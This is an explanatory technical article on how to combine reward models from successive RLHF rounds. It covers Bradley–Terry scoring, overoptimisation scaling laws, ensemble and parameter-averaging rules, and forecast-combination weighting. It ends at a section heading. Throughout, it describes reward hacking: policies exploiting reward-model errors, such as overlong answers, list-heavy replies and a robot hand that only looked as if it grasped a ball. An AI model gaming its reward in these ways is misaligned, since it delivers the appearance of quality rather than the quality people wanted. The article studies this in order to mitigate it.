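# How to combine successive reward models when each round is learned from new data

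## How reward models are trained in rounds, and what there is to combine

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they will prefer. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers of chat assistants often repeat this cycle, collecting new comparisons on the improved model, training a new reward model and optimising the language model again. By the fourth round, a developer has four reward models and four batches of comparisons, and has to choose which to use for the next stretch of training and how to combine them.

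### From comparisons to a score

A judge sees a prompt x and two responses, y0 and y1, and marks the better one. The developer uses many such judgments to train a reward model, which gives a score to any single response. In the usual design, which Lambert (2025) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer adds a small layer to a language model. This layer converts the model's final internal state into one number, R(x, y).

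The link between these numbers and the judge's marks is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that it wins a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. If the strength of a response is exp(R), this becomes

P(y0 preferred to y1) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y1) − R(x, y0))).

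When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A response that leads by one point has a 73% probability, and one that leads by three points has a 95% probability. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the judge chose, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a less confident one.

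The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore changes no predicted preference, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. This means comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. Two reward models can agree about every pair of responses and still give scores ten points apart, which complicates adding their scores together.

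### From a score to a policy

The model in training, seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses to a prompt, goes by the name of the policy. Policy optimisation changes it so that its responses earn a high average value of

R(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π_ref is a fixed reference policy, usually the model before this training began. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference and is zero when the two distributions are identical. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026.

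Chen and colleagues give an exact formula for the best policy for a given R and β. The new probability of a response is its probability under the reference policy times exp(R(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reference policy writes two equally good responses equally often, and the reward model overrates one of them by one point, then with β at 0.1 the optimised policy writes the overrated one exp(10), or about 22,000, times as often as the other.

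Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimise that doesn't change the network's weights. The policy generates n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The standard formula for the KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 responses.

### Why the score and the quality part company

A reward model learns from responses that some earlier policy wrote. Optimisation then moves the policy away from those responses towards higher-scoring ones, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, and the policy will learn to write answers that are longer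 than is useful. Reward models are particularly unreliable when scoring high-quality responses. Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found few such responses in their original data, so a reward model had little from which to learn the difference between a good response and a very good one.

Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward, the quality that the score should measure, falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. As Lambert explains, an overoptimised policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the score measures quality imperfectly.

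Measuring this takes a great many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, declared its scores to be the truth, and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. Such a stand-in is a "gold" reward model. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its labels, and policies trained against the small models while the researchers tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

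- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller b. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at n = 60,000. In their runs, a KL penalty did not raise the reinforcement learning curve but only stopped the policy at an earlier point on it, much as ending training early would. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

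More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A policy's peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Over this range, the number of comparisons grew five-hundredfold, but that square root grew by only 40%. According to their theory, a developer should let the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, and any further movement risks overoptimisation.

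That theory assumes that whoever picks the pairs for comparison knows nothing about the rewards, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to later work. Training in rounds is adaptive, because each new batch comes from a policy that earlier comparisons have already improved. The slow growth they found may therefore not apply to a developer who trains in rounds.

### The loop

Bai and colleagues proposed the repeated procedure and called it "iterated online RLHF". According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), they ran it weekly, sending fresh models to crowdworkers for new comparisons. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) write it as an algorithm in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. It starts from a policy π₀, a language model already trained on example answers. Round k then runs as follows.

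1. For each prompt, the latest policy πₖ₋₁ writes two responses.
2. Judges mark the better one, which gives a new batch of comparisons, Dₖ.
3. The developer trains a reward model Rₖ, on Dₖ alone or on Dₖ together with older batches.
4. The developer forms a single score Sₖ out of the reward models R₁ to Rₖ.
5. Policy optimisation against Sₖ, with a KL penalty, produces πₖ.

The point of going round again is that Rₖ learns from text that the current policy actually writes, so the policy starts the round on familiar ground. Gao and colleagues estimated what this is worth. Split a total distance d into k rounds of d/k each, suppose that every round follows their reinforcement learning curve with the same a and b, and add the gains:

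k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

The extra term, b d log k, is the benefit of using k rounds instead of one. Going from one round to four adds 1.39 b d, and going from four to eight adds another 0.69 b d. The paper did not test the assumptions behind the sum, and the formula must fail once the steps become very short. The formula also leaves out old reward models. It assumes that each round uses one new model, so a developer cannot use it to judge whether R₁ to R₃ are still useful once R₄ exists.

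In most accounts of the loop, step 3 keeps all the data, without much discussion. Bai and colleagues trained their final reward model on everything they had collected. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, the developers of LLaMA 2 began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) add the new pairs to the old data to form the next round's dataset, and Chen and colleagues describe a dataset that grows in the same way.

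Retraining on all the accumulated data is expensive. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses a version of the loop that trains a new reward model and a new policy from their starting points after every 400 batches, using all the comparisons so far. Retraining more often gives better results but means training more models. The paper's proposed method avoids this expense by continuously updating one reward model and one policy. Commercial systems also mix data of different ages. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chat models in production, combines older data from Llama 3.1 with periodically refreshed user conversations. A reward model helps select responses from those conversations.

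### Three places to combine

A developer can join the rounds in the data, in the scores or in the parameters of the reward models.

Joining the data, or data pooling, means training one new reward model on D₁ to Dₖ together. The best reason to do this is that the model is trained on all the evidence at once, so it can learn which patterns hold across every policy so far and which are specific to one round. Training takes more compute with each round, so Wolf and colleagues also consider sampling from every batch to keep the total amount of training data constant.

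Joining the scores means keeping the reward models separate and working on their outputs. Most of the possibilities fit one formula,

Sₖ(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + … + wₖRₖ(x, y),

where the combination weights w₁ to wₖ add up to one. Take-last puts the whole weight on Rₖ, and the case for it is that only the newest model has learned from responses like the ones the policy now writes. Score averaging in its plain form gives every model the weight 1/k, on the argument that mistakes which differ from model to model partly cancel. Between these two lie weights that decline with age, or that follow each model's accuracy on recent comparisons, and they suit a developer who thinks the old models know something but less than the new one. The worst-case score drops the weights and takes the lowest of the k scores. Its attraction is that a response which exploits a flaw in one reward model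 earns nothing by it unless all the others share the flaw. Averaging and worst-case scoring both require running k networks on every response during policy optimisation.

Parameter averaging combines the reward models into a single network. If the models have the same architecture and started from the same checkpoint, the developer can average each parameter across them. The hope is to get most of the benefit of averaging the models' scores while running only one model.

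A developer might train each Rₖ on pooled data and also average the results, although R₃ and R₄ would then share three batches of data and probably many mistakes. Reward models from successive rounds are also unusual ones to average. Research on combining reward models has mostly used networks that learned from the same comparisons and differ by chance, for instance in their random starting values, whereas R₁ and R₄ learned from the output of different policies. Wolf and colleagues mention this difference when reporting that their averages did less well than earlier work had suggested. Pooling was the most reliable choice in their simulations.

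### The resemblance to combining forecasts

Combining reward models is similar to combining economic forecasts. An economist with five forecasts of next year's inflation can trust the latest, average all five, weight them by their past record, or discount those made before some upheaval in the economy. Reward models are also imperfect estimates of one quantity. Once their scores are on a common scale, each can be written as the true reward plus an error, Rᵢ = r + eᵢ. A weighted average of the scores then equals r plus the same weighted average of the errors. Errors in different directions partly cancel, so the average improves on the individual models. An error that every model makes on the same response remains in the average whatever the weights.

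Forecasting research has decades of results on how to choose those weights, but they are hard to apply directly to reward models. An economist eventually learns what inflation was and can check each forecast against it, whereas the true reward of a response is "never observed", as Aouad and colleagues put it. The nearest substitute is the next batch of comparisons, on which a developer can count how often each old reward model agrees with the judges. This count is a rough measure because it covers only responses that the current policy already produces, and it tests their order, not how far apart they are. The labels are also noisy. When Aouad and colleagues drew their simulated labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, 33.6% contradicted the true order, so a perfect reward model would have agreed with only about two thirds of them. Gao and colleagues add that judges' labels can differ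 from what the judges want, and cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

The other obstacle is that policy optimisation selects responses for their high combined score, and a large positive error raises that score just as real quality does. Forecasts of inflation don't face this problem, because the inflation rate isn't selected to maximise the average forecast's error. Suppose that 1,000 responses are equally good and that the combined score misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The score is unbiased across all 1,000, which would satisfy a forecaster, but best-of-1,000 sampling keeps the response with the largest positive error, whose score is on average about 3.2 points too high. The selected responses then go to the judges in the next round, so the choice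 of Sₖ also affects what Rₖ₊₁ will learn.

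## Putting scores on one scale and merging them

Before combining R₁ to R₄, a developer has to make their scores comparable. Adding the same constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how well it fits the comparisons it was trained on, and those comparisons determine the spread of the scores only loosely. Some merging rules still work under these conditions, but others give misleading results.

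### Offset and spread

Suppose that two reward models score two responses to the same prompt. R₁ gives response A 1 point and response B 3 points, while R₂ gives A 2 points and B half a point. B has the higher average, 1.75 to 1.5, but A has the higher worst-case score, 1 to 0.5. Adding 10 to both of R₂'s scores changes none of its predictions about what people prefer. B still has the higher average, 6.75 to 6.5, but it now has the higher worst-case score too, 3 to 1. R₂ no longer affects the worst-case score, because its scores are never the lowest.

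Averaging avoids this problem. Adding a constant cᵢ(x) to model i adds wᵢcᵢ(x) to the combined score of every response to the prompt, so the differences between responses' scores stay the same, and so does the best policy under a KL penalty. The minimum and the median compare scores across models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that both are meaningless when the models have different constants. A penalty for disagreement has the same weakness, since it counts a difference in constants as disagreement.

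Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this during training by adding a small penalty to the loss. The penalty is proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, so it pulls the pair's average score towards zero. This works when all the models learn from the same pairs. Across rounds, R₁'s zero would be the average quality of first-round responses, and R₄'s would be the average quality of fourth-round responses. If the policy has improved in between, R₄ will give most responses lower scores than R₁ does, so the worst-case score will mostly be R₄'s, and running all four models will give nearly the same result as take-last.

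The spread of the scores varies for other reasons. The right gap between two responses' scores depends on how consistently judges prefer the better response. It is 2.9 points if they choose it 95% of the time and 1.1 points if they choose it 75% of the time. A round with less consistent judges therefore tends to produce a reward model with narrower scores, even if it ranks responses in the same order. Long training can have the opposite effect. Once a network ranks nearly all its training pairs correctly, further training can lower the loss by stretching all the scores, which makes the network more confident but no more accurate.

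In a weighted average, a wide spread acts like a larger combination weight. If sᵢ is the standard deviation of model i's scores across responses to a prompt, its share of the influence is

wᵢsᵢ / (w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ).

If a developer averages the scores of two models with standard deviations of 1 and 4, the second model has 80% of the influence even though the weights are equal. A response one standard deviation above the mean on the first model and one below it on the second scores 1.5 points below the combined mean.

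### Standardisation and calibration

Standardisation removes both differences. The developer has every reward model score the same sample of responses, subtracts each model's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

zᵢ(x, y) = (Rᵢ(x, y) − mᵢ(x)) / sᵢ.

Each prompt needs its own mean mᵢ(x), because the unknown constant differs from prompt to prompt. Sampling many responses to every prompt takes a lot of compute, but Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) describe a way to estimate such values with less in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They sampled 64 responses to each training prompt, scored them, and trained two more models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores for any prompt. It is safer to use one standard deviation for each reward model than one for each prompt. When all the sampled answers to an easy question are equally good,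 the spread of their scores is mostly noise, and dividing by it would magnify that noise.

Standardisation gives every reward model the same spread whether or not the model deserves it, so a model that ranks responses at random has as much influence as an accurate one. Calibration on held-out comparisons takes accuracy into account. For each model, the developer finds the multiplier aᵢ for which

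1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ [Rᵢ(x, y0) − Rᵢ(x, y1)]))

best predicts how often judges preferred y0. Suppose that responses with a three-point lead, which should win 95% of the time, win only 75% of the held-out comparisons. A multiplier of about 0.37 shrinks that lead to 1.1 points, which is the right size. A model that does no better than chance gets a multiplier of zero. These comparisons must be new to every model, since a reward model looks more reliable than it is on pairs it has memorised. In practice, this means keeping back part of the latest batch. The multiplier does nothing about the constants, so a developer who wants to use the minimum still has to subtract the means.

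### Rules for merging the scores

The table below applies five rules to two responses, each scored by five reward models on a common scale. All five give the first response 4 points. Four give the second response 3 points, and the fifth gives it 8. σ(t) means 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

| Rule | Formula | Scores 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | Scores 3, 3, 3, 3, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k | 4 | 4 |
| Median | middle score | 4 | 3 |
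| Worst-case score | min Rᵢ | 4 | 3 |
| Mean minus λ × variance, λ = 0.5 | mean − 0.5 × variance | 4 | 2 |
| Log-sigmoid sum, reference score 3 | Σ log σ(Rᵢ − 3) | −1.57 | −2.78 |

All five rules cost the same to run, but they differ in what happens when one of the networks is wrong.

Taking the mean of the models' scores reduces the effect of one model's error but does not limit it. If one of five models overrates a response by 10 points, the mean rises by 2, and the policy can earn still more reward by making the error larger. For this reason, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2024) does not count the mean as a conservative rule.

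The median doesn't depend on how far the highest score lies above the middle one. With five models, at least three must overrate a response before its median is too high. But the median also ignores a single low score, even when that score is the correct one.

The worst-case score guards against a flaw in any one model, but it also lets one model give a good response a low score. It also falls, on average, as the developer adds models. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point, the lowest of two scores is on average 0.56 points below the true reward, and the lowest of five is 1.16 points below. A shortfall that was the same for every response would do no harm, but this one is larger where the models disagree more, so it steers the policy towards responses on which they agree.

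Subtracting a multiple λ of the variance from the mean score penalises disagreement directly. Variance is measured in squared points, so doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the penalty, and a value of λ that suited one set of reward models may not suit the next. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation instead, which grows in proportion to the scores. In both versions, a higher score from one model can lower the total. With the variance penalty and λ at 0.5, this happens once that model's score is more than a point above the mean. In the table, the second response would get a total of 3 under this penalty if the fifth model also gave it 3, but it gets only 2 because that model gives it 8.

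### Adding log-sigmoid scores

Wang and colleagues derived the last rule in the table from a definition of a good response. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response, whose score is r_ref(x). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(R(x, y) − r_ref(x)). They then ask for a policy that writes what the original policy would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, such a policy multiplies the original probability of each response by the probability that the response is good. Optimisation with a KL penalty multiplies it by exp(score/β). With β at 1 the two match if the score is

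u(x, y) = log σ(R(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

When a response must satisfy several properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, Wang and colleagues assume that judgments of these properties are independent for any given response. The probability that the response is good in every respect is then the product of the separate probabilities, so the transformed scores can be added.

The transformation makes further gains worth less once a response is well above the reference. Suppose two responses would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, and the original policy is equally likely to produce either. Optimising the raw score with β at 1 makes the second about ten times as likely as the first, although people would hardly notice the difference. Optimising the transformed score makes it only 1.01 times as likely. The transformation also favours balanced responses. A response with a 90% chance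 of being good on each of two properties has the same total raw score as one with chances of 45% and 99%, but optimising the sum of the transformed scores makes the balanced response 1.8 times as likely as the other.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule with two reward models of 220 million parameters each, one trained on helpfulness comparisons and the other on harmlessness comparisons. They compared it with weighted sums of the raw scores, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reporting the best. The transformed sum produced more responses that improved on both properties at every KL divergence. The advantage was largest far from the original policy, where the raw sum led to overoptimisation. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid changed nothing. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made results worse, because the unknown constant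 then determines where the curve starts to flatten.

Reward models from successive rounds are meant to measure the same quality, so the independence assumption does not suit them. If R₁ to R₄ were identical, summing their transformed scores would give four times the transformed score of one model. This has the same effect as dividing β by four, so a developer could weaken the KL penalty unintentionally. Averaging the transformed scores avoids this and still limits how much a single model can add.

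### Experiments within one round

Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the worst-case score and the variance penalty in a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model was a reward model with 7 billion. They trained five smaller reward models on the same comparisons, covering 46,000 prompts. The five differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement among human judges.

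The first experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt and reward models of 44 million parameters. Combining five reward models improved the final gold score over the average result for a single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Using the mean score led to overoptimisation only with noisy labels, while using the worst-case score or the variance penalty did not lead to it with either kind of label.

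The researchers then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five models during training on noisy labels. It grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy optimised the mean, but by only about 20% under a variance penalty. Optimising the mean evidently moved the policy towards responses on which the models disagreed. Adding a fourth model to three helped noticeably, but a fifth made little further difference.

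Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human comparisons. To test whether reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning, the last stage of training, are different enough to correct each other's errors, they trained five language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed used in pretraining, and made five reward models from each. They repeated this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet when two of the largest models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they did not.

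The researchers then combined either five models from one pretraining run or one model from each of the five runs. The table shows how often the selected response beat one from the original policy, according to a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. All the reward models used for selection have 3 billion parameters.

| Reward models used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant's answers, best of 32 |
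|---|---|---|
| One | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, worst-case score | 88.3% | 79.2% |

For summaries, using reward models with different pretraining seeds more than doubled the gain from combining them. The choice of combining rule mattered less, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Conservative rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on the summary task. This fits Coste and colleagues' results, in which conservative rules helped with small models, noisy labels and a much longer search.

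Combining reward models did not prevent overoptimisation in reinforcement learning. When Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 on the summary task, the evaluating model's score for policies trained against single 220-million-parameter reward models fell from −0.40 to −1.78. With the mean of five pretraining seeds, it still fell from −0.37 to −0.82. The combined models also shared faults. In the human comparisons for the helpful-assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after optimisation about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length. Every reward model in the combination rewarded these changes, so no rule that works on their scores could have detected them. A later section gives the mathematics of such shared errors.

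The two studies probably differ partly because of their labels. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, and models may fit random noise differently. Human judgments also contain regular patterns that every model can learn, such as a slight preference for longer summaries.

### Averaging the parameters

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) tested averaging the parameters of several reward models, which leaves only one network to run. Averaging works for networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, because fine-tuning leaves them close enough together for their parameters to correspond. Otherwise, two networks that give identical scores may store the same information in different positions, since hidden units can be reordered without changing a network's output. Averaging their parameters would then mix unrelated quantities. Ramé and colleagues found that when two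 reward models shared a pretrained network, a weighted average of their parameters gave a model at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies. This does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random values.

Averaging the models still helps only if they differ. Ramé and colleagues varied the data order and the learning rate, and started the reward models from different checkpoints of the same fine-tuning run. They could not use different pretraining runs, which had given Eisenstein and colleagues their best results.

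When the networks are close together, averaging their parameters gives nearly the same scores as averaging their outputs, so a reward model with widely spread scores can still dominate. But the two methods treat rare features differently. In a simplified model, Ramé and colleagues consider a feature that each training run learns with probability p. The feature's strength is proportional to p under score averaging and to p² under parameter averaging, because averaging parameters weakens the feature both in the network's internal representation and in its final layer. A feature that one run in five learns keeps a fifth of its strength under score averaging but only a twenty-fifth under parameter averaging. This is an advantage if rare features mostly reflect memorised labelling mistakes. In an experiment with 25% of labels reversed, the parameter-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong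 labels than score averaging did, and was more accurate on summaries from new policies.

The main experiment used summaries, with a large language model supplying the preference labels. Policies trained against an average of six reward models did best. At its peak, such a policy won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on the best single reward model. The language model that supplied the labels also judged these comparisons, so the result shows how well the method recovers that model's preferences. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed overoptimisation but did not improve the best result. Ramé and colleagues suspect this was because the four additional models were less accurate. If so, adding less accurate old reward models to an average may not improve the best result either. They tested score averaging with only two models because of the computation it requires, so they did not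 compare the two methods at six or ten.

Production reports describe merging but rarely measure its effect. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google used parameter-averaged reward models trained on human feedback. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports averaging both reward models and policies from experiments with different versions of the data or different training settings. This comes closest to averaging across rounds, though different versions of a dataset may overlap heavily. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, merged policies in the same way and say that this made them more robust, but they give no separate figures for the merging.

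### Merging experts inside one model

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) obtained several sets of parameters from a single training run. They made eight copies, called "experts", of certain layers of a language model. One shared expert processed all the text and contributed 75% of each such layer's output. For each piece of text, a small routing network chose two, four or six of the other seven experts, which contributed the remaining 25%. After training on comparisons, they averaged the eight experts into one set of layers, keeping the shared expert's weight at 75% and fitting the weights of the other seven to 1,000 comparisons.

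The merged model ran as fast as an ordinary reward model, whereas four separate models took four times as long. Training it took about two hours, compared with one hour for a single model and four for the set of four. In PPO runs with reward models of 1.1 billion parameters, the versions trained with four or six active experts generally reached higher gold scores than the mean, the worst-case score, the variance penalty or WARM, though their gold scores still fell after peaking.

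The advantage over the plain mean was small. When another language model compared the resulting policies' answers, the six-expert version beat the mean of four reward models in 22.0% of cases, lost in 17.6% and tied in the rest. The four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The gold model was trained on the same comparisons as the models under test, so it may have given high scores to mistakes it shared with them. Fu and Xue also fitted the weights on 1,000 comparisons from the training data, which could favour experts that had memorised them.

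The method does not merge existing reward models, but a developer who has R₁ to R₄ could use its last step, averaging the models' parameters with weights fitted to new comparisons. The models would need a common starting network, so a developer who might want to do this should train every round's reward model from the same checkpoint. If the underlying language model changes between rounds, only the scores can be combined. A difference in training goals is less of an obstacle. Rame (2023), in *Rewarded Soups*, successfully merged networks that had been optimised for different rewards from a common start.

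### When the models come from different rounds

Coste, Eisenstein, Ramé, Fu and their colleagues combined models or experts that had learned from the same comparisons, so there was little reason in advance to trust one much more than another. When such models disagree about a response, the training data probably contained little about responses of that kind, so a lower score is a sensible precaution. Coste and colleagues left open whether combining helps as much when developers retrain on fresh comparisons. Wolf and colleagues later tried several of these rules across rounds.

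Reward models from different rounds can disagree because one was trained on relevant data and another wasn't. Suppose that by the third round the policy has begun to ask a short clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and judges like it. R₄ has learned this preference from their comparisons. R₁ was trained without any such responses and may give them a low score. The worst-case score would then be R₁'s, and a variance penalty would lower the total because the two models disagree, so both rules would discourage behaviour that the newest data support.

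The older model can also be the one trained on the relevant evidence. If early comparisons taught the policy to stop inventing references, later batches may contain no invented references. A reward model trained only on the latest batch then has no examples from which to learn that they are bad, and R₁'s low score is a useful warning. Because the scores are the same in both cases, one high and one low, a fixed rule that uses only the scores cannot identify which model to trust.

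Parameter averaging has a similar difficulty. It weakens features that few of the models have learned, which helps if those features are mostly noise. In Ramé and colleagues' simplified model, a feature present in only one of four reward models would keep a sixteenth of its strength, compared with a quarter under score averaging. If only R₄ has learned the feature, because judges could not have shown a preference for it in earlier rounds, parameter averaging removes most of what the latest round added.

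## Equal weights or estimated weights: what forecasting research found

Forecasters have argued for more than fifty years about how to choose the weights in a weighted average. There is a formula for the best weights, but forecasters who estimate them from past errors often do no better than those who weight every forecast equally. The reasons matter for a developer deciding how to weight four reward models, although some apply less to reward models than to economic forecasts.

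### The best weights when the errors are known

In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted in Granger 2001), J. M. Bates and Clive Granger argued against the usual practice of picking the better of two forecasts of the same event and discarding the other. They argued that the discarded forecast "nearly always contains some useful independent information", because it draws on different variables or assumes a different relationship between them. When they combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, the combined set could have a lower mean squared error than either original set.

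Their method carries over to two reward models on a common scale, if each score is the true reward plus an error that averages zero. Let the errors have standard deviations τ₁ and τ₂ and correlation ρ. If the first model has combination weight w and the second has 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

w²τ₁² + (1 − w)²τ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρτ₁τ₂.

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the Bates–Granger weight for the first model:

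w* = (τ₂² − ρτ₁τ₂) / (τ₁² + τ₂² − 2ρτ₁τ₂).

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, written q below. Any weight w other than w* raises the variance of the combined error above its minimum by q(w − w*)². A small mistake in the weight therefore adds very little variance, but doubling the mistake quadruples the increase.

With k models, the variances and covariances of the errors form a k × k matrix C, and the best weights are

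w* = C⁻¹1 / (1ᵀC⁻¹1),

where 1 stands for a column of k ones. At these weights, every model's error has the same covariance with the combined error. If one model had a lower covariance than the others, moving a little weight to it would reduce the variance. As Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016), the minimum variance is 1/(1ᵀC⁻¹1), which is never larger than that of the best single forecast. If the errors are uncorrelated, each weight is proportional to 1/τᵢ².

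Suppose a newer reward model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and an older model's error has a standard deviation of 1.2. The table gives the variance of the combined error for two values of the correlation between their errors.

| Weighting | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Older model alone | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Equal weights | 0.91 | 1.15 |
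| Weights that ignore the correlation (0.59 on the newer) | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| Best weights | 0.87 (0.68 on the newer) | 0.98 (1.29 on the newer, −0.29 on the older) |

At a correlation of 0.5, the older model is useful even though it is worse, and equal weights capture about two thirds of the possible gain. At 0.9, equal weights do worse than the newer model alone. For this pair, equal weights help only if the correlation is below 0.65.

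### When a weight turns negative

The older model's weight is negative when τ₁² − ρτ₁τ₂ is below zero, or equivalently when ρ is greater than τ₁/τ₂. In the example, this happens when the correlation is above 0.83.

The older model gets a negative weight because its errors tend to be in the same direction as the newer model's, but larger. At a correlation of 0.9, when the newer model overrates a response by one point, the older model overrates it by 1.08 points on average. So if the older model's score is higher, the newer model has probably overrated the response too. Subtracting some of the older score corrects for this.

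The correction depends on a good estimate of the correlation. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) gives this warning for any combination with negative weights. If the developer uses the weights 1.29 and −0.29 but the correlation is really 0.8, the error variance is 1.07, which is 7% higher than with the newer model alone. The gain would have been only about 2% if the estimated correlation had been right.

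Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) argue in *Too similar to combine?* that this is sensible but not optimal. Negative weights tend to appear when forecasts are highly correlated, and the estimated weights then vary a lot from sample to sample. Trimming reduces that variation, but there is no special reason to trim at zero. Radchenko and colleagues tuned the threshold for forecasting performance and improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment in the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters.

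### The forecast combination puzzle

Forecasters often find that estimated weights do worse than equal weights, even though the best possible weights would do at least as well. In 2004, James Stock and Mark Watson compared forecasts of output growth in seven developed countries and found the simple average among the most accurate methods. They called the repeated success of simple combinations the "forecast combination puzzle".

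Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review the evidence in *Forecast combinations*. In the first of Spyros Makridakis's forecasting competitions, which used 1,001 time series, the simple average beat the individual methods. In the M4 competition, which used 100,000 series, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple methods came sixth for point forecasts. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes Bates–Granger weights as performing poorly in practice.

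Estimated weights have also done well in some studies. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in a paper also called *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five ways of estimating weights, and two beat the simple average. The second-best entry in M4 also estimated its weights. It learned from many series at once how to weight nine forecasting methods using 42 statistical features of each series.

Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, took real GDP forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and formed every group of three forecasters who had all made predictions for more than 40 of the same quarters. The simple average did better on new data than estimated weights in about half of the 6,648 groups. Neither method was clearly better, although according to the formula, estimated weights should have done better more often.

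### Why estimated weights disappoint

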